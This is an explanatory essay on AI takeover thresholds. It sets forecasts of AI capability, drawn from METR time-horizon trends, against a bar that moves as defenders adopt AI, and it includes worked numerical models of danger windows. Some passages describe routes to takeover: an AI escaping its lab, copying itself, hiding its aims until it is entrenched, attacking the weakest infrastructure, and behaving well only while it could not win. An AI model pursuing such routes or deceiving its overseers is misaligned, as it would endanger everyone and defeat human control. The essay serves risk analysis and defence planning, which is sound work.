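# Rising takeover thresholds and the timing of danger from advanced AI

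## What a takeover threshold is

A takeover threshold, or "the bar" for short, is the lowest level of AI capability at which an attempt by AI systems to take control of the world would have a set chance of success, given the world's defences at the time. Some researchers who study catastrophic risk from AI expect companies to build systems that outperform humans at most kinds of work, and worry that those systems may pursue goals nobody intended. To estimate when the danger would begin, they compare how capable AI is becoming with the threshold.

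The takeover threshold depends on the world an AI would face when it tried to take over, but many forecasters measure it against today's world and hold it fixed. If companies, governments and armies adopt AI and become harder to overpower, the threshold rises, and the danger may come later than forecast, last only for a time, or never arrive. Adoption could also lower the threshold, for instance by putting AI systems in charge of more things worth seizing.

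### Takeover, capability and the bar

Takeover means AI systems gaining lasting control over the world against the will of the humans who now hold it. The essay *Without specific countermeasures* describes it as an uprising or coup by AI systems, possibly a violent one. An AI that copies itself onto rented servers or blacks out a city for a week has done damage but hasn't taken over, because it hasn't gained lasting control of the world. A general who uses obedient AI to seize a country also falls outside the definition, because a human ends up in charge.

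Capability means what an AI could do if it tried, regardless of what anyone uses it for. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety group Redwood Research, gave about a 25% chance that within four years AI would be able to largely automate an AI company. His estimate was for the capability existing, even if no one had deployed it. Takeover forecasts are also usually about capability. They cover frontier models, the most capable models in existence at a given time, whether or not they have been released.

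A takeover threshold depends on an AI's surroundings as well as on the AI itself. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) separates factors inside an AI system (its capabilities and propensities) from factors outside it, such as its intended use and operating environment. A model with administrator rights at an electricity company is more dangerous than the same model on an isolated test machine. Likewise, the capability an AI would need to take over the world depends on how well people secure their computers, how fast they notice an intrusion, who controls the weapons and factories, and what AI the defenders have.

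In symbols, let C be the capability of the strongest AI, D the state of the world's defences, and p(C, D) the chance that a takeover attempt succeeds. Pick a cut-off q, say 25%. Then the bar is

B(D) = the smallest C for which p(C, D) ≥ q.

A forecaster with a **fixed bar** works out B for today's defences and uses that number for every later year. With a **rising bar**, B grows as society adopts AI and strengthens its defences. A **danger window** is a period in which C is above B. Under a fixed bar, once the window opens, it stays open unless AI becomes less capable. Under a rising bar, it can close if defences catch up before anything irreversible happens.

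Treating C as a single number is a simplification, because an AI might be very good at breaking into computers but bad at running a mine. Which skill matters more depends on how the AI would try to take over.

### The dispute over "takeover-capable AI"

Greenblatt has tried to define the threshold with the term "takeover-capable AI". An AI met the original definition if the chance of takeover would be more than 25% in a world where no other actors had access to powerful AI. Several routes to takeover counted. The AI might escape, build a more powerful AI under its own control, and let that one take over. It might also help its developers grab power, or partner with an adversary of the United States.

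A commenter objected that AI of this kind may already exist. If a leading AI company knew that nobody else would ever have powerful AI, it could build the next few generations unopposed, and it would not be absurd to estimate its chance of taking over, if it wanted to, at 25%. That chance would come almost entirely from the absence of competitors rather than from the present model's abilities. The commenter proposed requiring that the AI itself have more than a 25% chance of taking over. It could use human helpers, including people who think the AI is assisting them, but the original AI must hold the power at the end. Current systems clearly do not meet this requirement.

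Greenblatt agreed that the notion was problematic and proposed another. Under this definition, an AI is takeover-capable once people could not prevent a plausible takeover through any realistic action on human-run institutions, such as companies and governments, over the next few months. This can happen in two ways. The AI may be able to take over by itself, in a way that pressure on human institutions could not undo. A rogue copy running inside OpenAI would not qualify if outsiders could defeat it by forcing the company to improve its security. Alternatively, a group of humans may be able to take over with the AI almost immediately and then resist any intervention.

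The commenter also asked what plausible intervention would keep China's chance of takeover below 25% if no other country could build powerful AI, since China could develop its own supply chains and put its data centres underground. Greenblatt replied that delay counts as prevention, and that the aim was to mark the point at which even aggressive intervention by many parties might come too late.

The choice of definition changes the date. Imagine a company that builds a much stronger model every year.

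- The 2027 model can do most of the company's research but would not last a week on the run. If every competitor lost access to powerful AI, the company could use it to build stronger systems until nobody could resist. It meets Greenblatt's original definition.
- The 2028 model could smuggle out a copy of itself, and would have a 30% chance of ending up in control if the authorities carried on as normal. It meets the commenter's version. A government that forced an emergency security overhaul on the company within three months would still stop it, so it fails Greenblatt's revised test.
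- The 2030 model would have a good chance even after the overhaul, and passes that test as well.

So the "year of takeover-capable AI" is 2027, 2028 or 2030 depending on the definition, even if everyone agrees on what the models can do. The definitions could also be met in a different order. If a small group of humans could use the 2028 model for a lightning coup, Greenblatt's revised definition would be met in 2028, although the AI would not hold power.

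The bar B(D) is closest to the commenter's repair, but it includes the defences explicitly. Greenblatt's revision is also useful because it makes the world's ability to respond part of the test. If governments could do more in a few months than they can now, the date would be later even if the AI were unchanged.

### How forecasters arrive at a date

A forecaster needs a trend in capability and a bar on the same scale, and reads off the date at which they cross. If capability now stands at C₀ and doubles every T months, it reaches a fixed bar B after

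T × log₂(B / C₀) months.

Many people turn to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, for the trend. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced METR's best-known measure, the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. It then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. The horizon is the human time at which that predicted chance is 50%.

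Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the more recent doubling time at about 3.6 months. The best public models now have horizons of several working days.

As an illustration, if takeover required a time horizon 64 times as long as the one METR measured in November 2026, AI would need six doublings to reach that threshold. At the current pace of 3.6 months per doubling, that would take about 22 months, until autumn 2028. At the older pace of seven months, it would take until spring 2030. A threshold ten times higher would add 3.3 doublings, or about one year at the current pace. People who assume a fixed threshold can therefore be vague about where it lies and still name a date with some confidence, because when growth is this fast,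 even a large error in the threshold changes the date only a little.

The slope of the trend is more certain than its level. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. At 3.6 months per doubling, a factor of 2.3 corresponds to a little over four months.

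A change in the shape of the curve would matter far more. In a note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) pointed to a timelines model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which horizons can grow faster than exponentially. Changing one of the model's parameters, for which there is little data, can move the predicted arrival of the first automated coder anywhere between 2028 and 2050.

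Even short-range forecasts of this kind go wrong. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster now at METR, extended the trend in January 2026, when the best measured model had a horizon of about five hours. The long-run pace implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year, and Cotra guessed 24 to allow for a recent speed-up. By March a new model had been measured at about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called the forecast much too conservative. The 95% confidence interval for that model's estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's November figures come from a suite with longer tasks, so they do not establish how far off the guess was.

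### Why task length does not measure takeover ability

The bar of 64 times the current horizon is invented, and nobody has a defensible figure to replace it. One reason is that METR's tasks are mostly software tasks, and horizons in other areas can be very different. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use, and estimated one 2025 model's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. A takeover would probably require persuasion, secrecy, logistics and some control over physical things, and a software score is weak evidence of ability in any of these.

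The tasks are also self-contained, with clear instructions and answers that a program can usually check. As of January 2026, none of them involved interacting with a human, let alone one trying to stop the model. METR has since added tasks that call for judgment, and models do worse on them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one that required models to design new AI evaluations. METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, though the newest models came closer than those of a year earlier.

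Everyday work also shows a gap. The investor Ramez Naam used internal data from OpenAI and Google DeepMind to estimate the length of real tasks that models complete 80% of the time. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports his estimates as 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolating from METR's chart gives figures 33 and 41 times higher, respectively.

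A 50% success rate is a sensible standard for comparing models, but it is far too low for carrying out a conspiracy. A plan with 20 steps, each of which works half the time, succeeds about once in a million tries. At 95% per step, it succeeds about 36% of the time. An AI can often retry a failed coding task, but a failed attempt to steal its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) may alert the people who can shut it down. METR says it cannot estimate time horizons at 99% reliability without much larger and better sets of tasks.

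The scale is uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold jumps. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, claims more broadly that no existing measure of AI capability has equal steps, so a small gain in score can reflect a large gain in real ability, or the reverse. If Lewis is right, models can still be ranked, but statements such as "halfway to the bar" have no clear meaning.

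All of these are problems with measuring C. The bar raises a separate problem, because a time horizon contains no information about D. A model would get the same score whether the world had excellent computer security or none.

The measure is still relevant to takeover because AI research is much closer to METR's tasks than a coup is, and an AI that is good at that research could build a stronger successor or speed up the company that builds one. A steep trend is a reason to expect C to keep rising quickly, but it does not show how high C has to go.

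### When it is possible, when an AI would try, and how likely it is

"When will AI take over?" runs together three questions with different answers.

One is when takeover becomes feasible, meaning when C first exceeds B(D). A crossing date addresses only this one of the three.

An AI would try to take over only if it could plan towards goals, power over the world would serve those goals, and an attempt looked better to it than the alternatives. An AI far above the takeover threshold may lack such goals and never try. One below the threshold, with a 10% chance of success, might still try if it expects its developers to replace it soon with a stronger AI that has different goals. This complicates safety testing, because an AI that could not win has a reason to behave well whatever its goals are. Researchers disagree about how well good behaviour below the threshold predicts behaviour above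 it.

METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* treats these matters separately. Under "control", assessors determine whether a company's internal AI agents could cause serious harm without being caught. Under "alignment", they study the company's past incidents and whether training may have hidden evidence of worse problems. A third heading covers how much AI is accelerating the company's research, which affects how fast C is growing.

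The last question is how likely catastrophe is overall, which depends heavily on how humans respond. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) describes five scenarios in decreasing order of safety effort, and puts the risk of AI takeover at 7% in the best and 75% in the worst. These figures are one researcher's judgments and do not come from a model. Even so, the tenfold spread is large, and a crossing date doesn't capture it. Two forecasters could agree on the month when takeover becomes feasible while one puts the risk at 7% and the other at 75%.

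## The argument that adopting AI raises the threshold

The claim that adopting AI raises the takeover threshold comes from a dispute about how fast an AI could improve itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, has long warned of "foom", in which an AI goes from roughly one person's ability to a whole civilisation's within days or hours, then disempowers humanity. The engineer Jacob Cannell argued in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, an April 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, that a fast foom is possible but unlikely.

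Much of the post is about computing limits. An AI that improves itself has to train a better successor, and training takes chips. Cannell estimated that fewer than a million high-end AI chips existed, which together could perform about 10²⁶ operations a day. Training a human-level AI would take between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ operations, and each further level about ten times more. At the high end, an AI that had seized every chip on Earth would still need more than a week to get one level above human. At the low end, it might gain three levels in a week. The chip count is from 2023 and is now far too low, and Cannell expected hardware growth to loosen these limits eventually.

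Cannell added that every year of hardware growth without foom also "raises the bar for foom", because AI makes the people who use it more capable. Cannell made the same claim about software. Each year that researchers fail to find a radically better design is evidence that such a design is hard to find, and meanwhile civilisation becomes harder to outcompete. A year of growth therefore gives a rogue AI more chips to exploit, but everyone else also has better AI. Cannell didn't estimate the size of either effect, so the post doesn't establish which is larger. The bar for foom is also a little different from the takeover threshold, since an AI might seize control of a civilisation without vastly outcompeting it.

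A commenter on the post replied that the rising bar is an assumption that need not hold for civilisation, and expressed it in what they called "nonsense-math". Suppose the average person with current technology has capability X, and an AI would need X + M to form a singleton, meaning a single agent in control of the world. The assumption is that if technology raises the average person's capability to Y, an AI would then need at least Y + M.

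For example, let X be 10 and M be 5, so the bar is 15. If people advance to 14, the bar is at least 19. The same AI, with a capability of 16, would have been above the old bar but is below the new one.

The choice of a constant margin is less important than it looks. If an AI had to be 1.5 times as capable as people, the bar would go from 15 to 21. Lewis's doubt about whether any capability scale has equal steps applies here too, because a constant ratio on one scale is a constant margin on another. Under both versions the bar goes up when people become more capable, and that direction depends on four premises:

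1. Whether a takeover succeeds depends on how capable the AI is relative to whoever opposes it.
2. Adopting AI makes the defenders more capable.
3. Their gain reaches the places an attack would go through.
4. Adoption doesn't also lower the bar by more than it raises it.

### Relative and absolute capability

Some sceptics of AI takeover think that whether a takeover would succeed depends almost entirely on relative capability. They worry much more about a few actors pulling far ahead than about everyone's AI getting better. If every rogue AI faces a thousand equally capable AIs that work for people, making all of them ten times as capable brings the rogue no closer to winning.

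Sceptics also argue that specialisation would make takeover harder. To take over, a single AI would have to be close to the best in the world at strategy, persuasion, hacking, engineering and running large organisations. In an economy full of AI, specialised systems might beat it in each of those fields, much as no single person is both the best surgeon and the best general. But while an adult usually improves in one or two fields at a time, general-purpose models tend to improve in many at once, as OpenAI's GPT-4 did over GPT-3. The newest general model could therefore lead in several fields, at least until others build specialised systems of the same generation.

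Relative capability describes hacking well, because an intruder competes directly with whoever is monitoring the network. It describes biology less well, because a pathogen infects people regardless of how good their software is. In *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, Otto and SammyDMartin (2025) rate biology as strongly favouring the attacker at present, though they call their ratings speculative. Defenders can still screen orders for synthetic DNA, watch for new pathogens and design vaccines faster. So better defenders help even here, but they may need a very large gain in capability to offset a small one by the attacker.

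A more serious problem is that the thousand AIs assumed to be friendly may not be. In the discussion under Cannell's post, one commenter notes that training is so expensive that the world will have many copies of a few digital minds. If a flaw in training makes one copy turn on its users, the others may have the same flaw, and all thousand could attack. The relative-capability argument helps only if people have loyal AI systems that don't all fail in the same way.

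### What defenders gain from AI

Cannell's evidence that people put new technology to use quickly comes from video games. A more powerful generation of hardware appeared every few years, and programmers soon learned to use nearly all of its capacity. This is decent evidence about skilled programmers in a competitive business, but a water company with a small IT department is under much less pressure to get the most out of new technology.

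Otto and SammyDMartin make a more direct case for defensive gains. They list ways AI could strengthen defences, such as detecting unusual activity on networks, proving that code has no flaws of a certain kind, tracing where a video came from, and countering drones around power stations. They add that most of these fields already have experts who will use AI whenever they find it helpful. If so, defences should improve without anyone setting out to prevent an AI takeover.

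However, some of the capability people gain by adopting AI does not raise the takeover threshold. A firm that uses AI to write advertisements becomes more productive but no harder to hack. X in the commenter's formula is the capability of the average person, while the threshold depends on the ability to notice and stop an attack. Economic growth can improve that ability indirectly, but only if society spends some of the added wealth on security.

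Otto and SammyDMartin also suggest filling the economy with loyal AI, so that a rogue AI finds fewer jobs and less money to earn. But they note that loyal AI can fill only legal niches, which leaves theft and extortion open, and that a rogue AI may not need a large role in the economy before it attacks.

The law creates a broader asymmetry. Human owners are liable for what a defensive AI does, so in practice it has to obey the law. An attacking AI can copy itself onto any server it manages to break into, pay helpers out of hacked bank accounts and manipulate people into serving its interests. Otto and SammyDMartin go through the kinds of organisation that might run a defensive AI, and each has limits:

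- A private security company can protect its clients' systems but can do little on anyone else's.
- A police force can act only after the attacker breaks a law, and only on its own territory. If an AI could take over by legal persuasion alone, the police could not stop it.
- An army can act abroad, but usually not against its own citizens, and a foreign government may treat its actions as war.
- A security service has more freedom, at the risk of an international crisis if another state finds out.
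- An AI that had taken over the functions of a state could do whatever the constitution allows. By then, people would need to trust it about as much as they feared the attacker.

The owner of a dangerous AI may also not believe it is dangerous, or may want it to take over because they think it would govern better. Without the owner's consent, perhaps only the police could act against it. Governments could pass laws that allow defensive AI to do more, but those laws might themselves threaten citizens, and would be hard to pass while few voters worry about AI takeover.

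The law also gives defenders some advantages. They can hire people openly, use official communication channels, call on the authorities, and rely on public trust. An attacker has to steal or fake all of these while staying hidden. Otto and SammyDMartin don't settle which side gains more overall.

A constant legal handicap on defenders would lower the takeover threshold, but the threshold could still rise as defenders improved. The handicap is more worrying if it grows. Suppose it takes a day to get a court order to shut down a suspicious data centre. That delay hardly matters if an AI needs six months to prepare, but if it needs only six hours, the order will arrive too late, however good the defenders' AI is. So unless legal procedures speed up along with attacks, defenders will be unable to use some of the capability they gain.

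### The weakest route

An attacker gets to choose where to attack, and three of the commenter's objections to the rising bar follow from this.

One objection is that people adopt technology unevenly. Google might improve its computer security while, in the commenter's example, "Backwater State University" does not. The commenter might keep up with the latest AI impersonation scams, but the commenter's grandmother won't. How much this matters depends on what the laggards control. A rogue AI could run copies of itself on a university's computers and get money from scam victims, but neither would give it control of an army. A weapons laboratory or an electricity grid with outdated defenses would be a much better target.

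Another objection is that a takeover plan might require control of only part of the population or infrastructure. The commenter compares this to manipulating a presidential election, where a campaign needs only enough votes to win, so it can concentrate on the people who are easiest to persuade and ignore the best-informed. The commenter offers no takeover plan of this kind, but warns that failing to think of one doesn't prove that none exists. The warning is fair, but the size of the problem remains unknown.

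The commenter also expects society to fix the weaknesses that people exploit, or expect others to exploit, and to leave many of the rest alone. Few people are psychopaths, and fewer still are fanatical ones, so an attack that would appeal only to them may never have happened. For example, criminals who hack hospitals usually want a ransom. A hospital with good backups is fairly well protected against them, but it may have no defense against an intruder that wants no money and is willing to wait for years.

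A failed takeover attempt would reveal some of these weaknesses. Governments would tighten security and monitor AI more closely, which would raise the threshold for the next AI. Otto and SammyDMartin think early failed attempts are plausible, partly because an AI could overestimate its chances. But an AI that waited until it was ready would give no such warning, and the weakness it planned to exploit would stay unfixed.

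The effect of all this on the bar is easy to write down. Let Bᵢ be the capability an AI would need in order to take over by route i. Ignoring plans that combine routes, the bar is the lowest of them:

B = min(B₁, B₂, …, Bₙ).

Suppose an AI needs a capability of 60 to take over through cyberattacks, 80 by manipulating officials and 100 by seizing weapons. The takeover threshold is 60, the difficulty of the easiest route. If society makes the last two routes 50 points harder, the average difficulty rises from 80 to about 113, but the threshold stays at 60. If society instead makes only cyberattacks harder, by 35 points, the threshold rises by just 20, because manipulating officials becomes the easiest route. A forecaster who used the average improvement to estimate the rise in the threshold would be wrong in both cases.

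Otto and SammyDMartin state an extreme version, the "single domain theorem". If an attacker can win in one domain, and winning there is enough for takeover, then the defenders' strength in every other domain is useless. This undermines the "Swiss cheese" approach to security, in which defenders stack imperfect layers so that each covers holes in the others. The theorem is true almost by definition, but nobody has shown that winning in any single domain is enough for takeover. Otto and SammyDMartin themselves say it is unclear how strong an AI would have to be in one domain.

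Their example is an AI that escapes from its training environment, persuades someone to copy it onto a computer connected to a weapon of mass destruction, fires the weapon, and threatens to do so again unless humanity obeys. Defenders could stop this at several points. Better containment would prevent the escape, a suspicious technician could refuse to copy the files, and a weapon with no network connection would be out of reach. The attacker can choose among routes, but has to complete every step of the one it picks. Adoption therefore only has to strengthen defenses against at least one necessary step on every route that is easy enough to matter.

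Some routes to takeover also begin in places that wider adoption barely affects. In what Otto and SammyDMartin call a "blitz", an AI attacks during or shortly after its development, starting inside the laboratory that built it, so the first obstacle is the AI company's own security. Millions of firms may have improved their defences with earlier models, but the people guarding the new model face a system that nobody outside the company has used.

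### When adoption gives AI more to take

The commenter's remaining objection is that a tool can make people more capable and more vulnerable at the same time. If everyone had a personal AI agent that knew all their passwords and automatically switched to the latest model, people would get more done, but they would also share a single point of failure. A bad update, or a new model with goals of its own, would reach all their accounts at once. A different commenter on Cannell's post had a similar reason for doubting that relying on machines makes the world safer: a dangerous AI could use the internet to reach a great many other systems.

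The effect can be large. In the earlier example, a plan has 20 steps, each of which works half the time. If people have already granted the access that ten of those steps were meant to gain, the AI has to complete only the other ten, and its chance of success rises about a thousandfold, to one in a thousand, even though the AI is no more capable than before. If each step works 95% of the time, the chance of success rises from 36% to 60%.

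*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, 2025) distinguishes three things that people control when they put an AI to work. The deployment context is the job and the setting, such as scheduling at a hospital or targeting in an army. Affordances are the tools and connections through which the AI can affect the world. Permissions are the authorisations to use them. For example, an AI might have a connection to a payment system but need a person's approval for each transfer.

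Stix and colleagues expect economic and strategic pressure to push AI into higher-stakes jobs, with more tools and fewer restrictions. Unless society manages this carefully, they argue, it will probably reach a "state of vulnerability". In that state, AI systems have enough resources, access and ability to cause a loss of control, or could acquire what they lack on their own, and only a trigger is missing. The trigger could be misalignment, meaning that an AI pursues goals its developers did not intend, or an ordinary malfunction, so even a complete solution to the alignment problem would leave some risk.

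Apart from the malfunctions, a state of vulnerability is close to the condition C ≥ B. Society can reach that state if AI becomes more capable, or if people give existing AI enough access to lower the bar to its level. Stix and colleagues use a theoretical model of possible futures to argue that society is very unlikely to avoid a loss-of-control threat forever. They don't estimate how likely any particular scenario is, and their strictest category of loss of control is human extinction, which is different from takeover.

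Much of their advice concerns how people adopt AI. They recommend giving a system only the permissions its task requires, a rule known in computer security as least privilege, and weighing the benefits of reduced oversight against the dangers. They warn that a future AI may manipulate its users into granting it more permissions. But they also recommend AI-assisted monitoring, so they don't oppose adoption as such. An AI that reads a company's network logs and reports anything odd to a person improves the company's defences with very little authority, whereas one that can rewrite the company's systems without asking anyone has a great deal. Figures for how many firms use AI don't distinguish between these uses, though the first could raise the takeover threshold and the second could lower it.

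As people adopt AI, one kind of attack can also become harder while another becomes easier. A blitz exploits weaknesses that exist whether or not anyone has given the AI a job, and better security makes it harder. Otto and SammyDMartin contrast it with a slower takeover, in which the AI first becomes part of the economy and perhaps the armed forces, hides its aims, directs the construction of automated factories or robots, and strikes only once it is well entrenched. This slower plan depends on adoption, because the AI has less to seize as people hand over more work.

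The gradual-disempowerment argument goes further, because it doesn't depend on an AI attempting a coup. Governments and companies pay attention to ordinary people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI does most of the work, that need weakens. Each organisation may still have a good reason to hand its next decision to AI, since waiting for a human would make it slower than its competitors. Eventually people might no longer be able to change course. The counterargument is that people could keep legal ownership and the vote, and use them to direct AI systems that obey. The dispute is largely about whether those rights would last once the people holding them had little economic or military power.

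The takeover threshold fits this scenario poorly, because B is defined by whether a takeover attempt succeeds, and this scenario may not involve an attempt. The threshold does apply near the end of the scenario. If AI systems already run the factories, the police and the courts, an AI that decides to ignore human instructions needs far less ability than one that must first win control of them. Stix and colleagues leave human disempowerment out of their analysis because of its uncertain nature.

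None of these arguments quantifies the net effect. The commenter who raised the four objections would still bet that technology makes takeover harder overall, "but with very high uncertainty". That seems about right on the evidence so far, since the reasons to expect new vulnerabilities are about as good as the good reasons to expect defenders to improve. Otto and SammyDMartin also conclude that the balance between attack and defence is uncertain, and that a world with many AI systems might face an existential threat even if developers had solved alignment.

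### When the bar rises, stands still or falls

Suppose that the easiest route to takeover runs through the electricity grid, and that every country is adopting AI quickly.

The takeover threshold rises if grid operators use AI to find and repair flaws in their own systems, a person still has to approve any command that could cut off a city, and the AI doing the checking is loyal. It rises only to the difficulty of the next-easiest route to takeover, so defenses have to improve elsewhere too. Those improvements also have to outpace any new access that operators give AI. How long the higher threshold would delay the danger depends on how quickly frontier AI capabilities are advancing.

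If banks and ministries adopt AI for their own defence but grid operators don't, the takeover threshold doesn't rise. Society may be richer and much better defended on average, but an AI that could have taken over through the grid last year still can. The threshold also stays the same if grid operators improve their security but grant new access that cancels out the gain.

The threshold falls if the operators, to save money, let an AI switch the grid by itself, especially if they all use the same model. Better intrusion detection won't help much against a system that already has permission to give the orders. The operators could raise the threshold again by withdrawing that permission, provided they can still run the grid without the AI.

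## How a moving threshold changes the forecast date

A rising takeover threshold delays the danger. The length of the delay depends on how fast AI improves, how much of each improvement reaches the defenders, and how long it takes to reach them. A small model illustrates how these factors combine, using round numbers that are not meant as forecasts.

### The model

Let c(t) be the capability of the strongest AI in year t, in doublings above today's level, so that c(0) = 0. It grows by g doublings a year. Today's bar is B, also in doublings. If B = 8, an AI would have to be 2⁸ = 256 times as capable as today's best to have the set chance of taking over. The bar in year t is

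b(t) = B + k × [c(t − L) − c(−L)].

L is the adoption lag, the number of years between a capability first existing and defenders using it widely. In year t, defenders have the frontier AI of year t − L. Growth counts from year −L because today's defenders use AI from L years ago, and B already includes whatever that AI does for them. With a one-year lag, defenders have the AI of year −1 today and will have the AI of year 2 in year 3, a gain of three years of progress.

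The pass-through, k, is the share of each gain in AI capability that raises the takeover threshold. If k = 0, the threshold is fixed. If k = 0.5, the threshold doubles every time AI becomes four times as capable. If k = 1, the threshold rises as fast as AI capability, so the margin between them stays constant, as a commenter on *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* proposed. A negative k means adopting AI weakens society overall, for instance because operators let AI operate switches on the electricity grid without approval.

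### Steady growth

Suppose AI has grown at a constant pace for at least L years and continues to do so. Capability in year t is gt, and the growth that has reached defenders since today is also gt. The two lines meet when gt = B + kgt, so the crossing date is

t = B / (g(1 − k)).

For a fixed bar, this is B/g. The dates below assume B = 8 and g = 2 (AI doubles every six months).

| Pass-through k | Calculation | AI crosses the bar |
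|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed bar) | 8 / (2 × 1) | Year 4 |
| 0.5 | 8 / (2 × 0.5) | Year 8 |
| 1 | the gap stays at 8 doublings | Never |
| −0.25 (adoption weakens society) | 8 / (2 × 1.25) | Year 3.2 |

A forecaster who assumes a fixed threshold would predict year 4 in every case. That is four years too early if the threshold rises by half of each capability gain, and almost ten months too late if adoption lowers the threshold.

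If a forecaster remeasures the bar every few years but each time assumes it will stay fixed, the forecast date will slip. With k = 0.5, the bar is at 10 and AI is at 4 in year 2, so the remaining six doublings put the crossing in year 5. In year 4, the bar is at 12 and AI is at 8, which moves the forecast to year 6. With k = 1, the forecast would always put takeover four years away. A slipping date is only weak evidence of a rising bar, because a forecaster who set B too low and kept correcting it would see the same pattern.

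The lag L doesn't appear in the formula because today's bar already reflects it. Defenders are behind today, and under steady growth they stay equally far behind. If they could adopt new AI instantly, the bar would be kgL doublings higher. Cutting the lag from a year to six months would therefore raise the bar once, by half a doubling if k = 0.5, and move the crossing from year 8 to year 8.5. With k = 0.8, the same cut would delay the crossing by two years, from year 20 to year 22, because AI gains on the bar more slowly.

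Errors in B also shift the date more when the threshold is rising. A threshold ten times higher is 3.3 doublings higher. At two doublings a year, that delays the date by 1.7 years if the threshold is fixed, 3.3 years if k = 0.5, and 8.3 years if k = 0.8. A forecaster with a vague estimate of the threshold can therefore name a rough date only if the threshold is fixed.

Errors in k, the pass-through, distort the forecast date more. The crossing comes in year 40 if k = 0.9, in year 80 if k = 0.95, and never if k = 1. Nobody has measured k nearly precisely enough to distinguish between these values.

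### A burst of progress

Now let k = 1 and L = 1, so that AI would never reach the threshold under steady growth. Growth is two doublings a year as before, except between year 4 and year 5, when it is twelve, or one a month. This example does not address whether such jumps are likely.

AI is at 8 in year 4, at 20 in year 5, and gains two a year from then on. A year ago it was at −2, so the moving bar is 8 + c(t − 1) + 2, or 10 + c(t − 1). During the jump, defenders are still adopting the slow progress of the year before, and the bar is only 8 + 2t. AI catches up with it when

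8 + 12(t − 4) = 8 + 2t, which gives t = 4.8.

After year 5, AI progress slows and defenders begin to benefit from the jump. The takeover threshold is now 18 + 12(t − 5), and AI capability is 20 + 2(t − 5). The two are equal at t = 5.2, when the window closes, having been open for 0.4 years, or about five months.

With a lag of two years, the window still opens at year 4.8, but the defenders don't benefit from the jump until year 6. From then on the bar is 20 + 12(t − 6) and AI is at 22 + 2(t − 6), so the window shuts at year 6.2. It lasts about 17 months, and AI is two doublings above the bar for a year in the middle.

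| Year | Capability | Fixed bar | Moving bar, L = 1 | Moving bar, L = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 8 | 16 | 16 |
| 4.8 | 17.6 | 8 | 17.6 | 17.6 |
| 5 | 20 | 8 | 18 | 18 |
| 5.2 | 20.4 | 8 | 20.4 | 18.4 |
| 6 | 22 | 8 | 30 | 20 |
| 6.2 | 22.4 | 8 | 30.4 | 22.4 |
| 7 | 24 | 8 | 32 | 32 |

AI crosses the fixed threshold in year 4 and stays above it. A forecaster using that threshold would predict the start of the danger almost ten months too early, and would expect the danger to be permanent when it lasts either five or 17 months.

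With k = 1, AI is above the bar whenever it has gained more than B + gL doublings in the last L years. For a one-year lag, the limit is ten doublings in twelve months, and the jump reaches it at 4.8. Whether AI is above the bar therefore depends on how much of its capability is too new for defenders to have adopted, rather than on its total capability.

The lag can also determine whether a window opens. If defenders needed only nine months to adopt new AI, a window would open only if AI gained more than 9.5 doublings in nine months, and it gains only nine even at the fastest point of the jump. Faster adoption therefore helps much more than it does under steady growth, where it only postpones the crossing.

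The window in this example closes because the burst ends. If AI kept gaining twelve doublings a year, it would stay above the one-year bar indefinitely, since twelve is more than ten. Defenders would still adopt every frontier advance, but they would do so too late.

The result also depends on whether pass-through is full. With k = 0.8 and a one-year lag, the same jump opens a window from about year 4.6 to year 5.5. By year 6 the threshold is 3.6 doublings above AI, but AI then gains on it by 0.4 doublings a year and crosses it permanently in year 15. A temporary window can therefore come before a permanent one, and a quiet decade between them would not show that the danger had passed. With k = 0.5, the window opens at about year 4.4 and never closes.

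Changes of pace in the real data have been much smaller than this. METR (2026) found that time horizons doubled every 197 days over the whole period it measured, but every 131 days from 2023 on, or 1.9 and 2.8 doublings a year. Part of the change comes from the new set of tasks, since METR's previous set had given 165 days for the years since 2023. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* estimates growth at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, and predicts a return to the slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) takes up a sizable share of spending on computing.

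Tenfold growth a year is 3.3 doublings. If the growth rate in the model rose today from 2 doublings a year to 3.3 and stayed there, the fixed-bar date would move from year 4 to year 2.4. With k = 1 and a one-year lag, the margin would shrink from 8 doublings to 6.7 over the first year and then stay there. Evidence that AI is speeding up is therefore much more alarming under a fixed bar than under a moving one, at least if pass-through is complete.

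### Why the frontier stays ahead

Under steady growth, the AI that defenders use is always gL doublings behind the best. Defenders may not catch up eventually, even though old capabilities get cheaper every year. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) explain why in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. They discuss the spread of capabilities among AI developers, but much the same reasoning applies to defenders.

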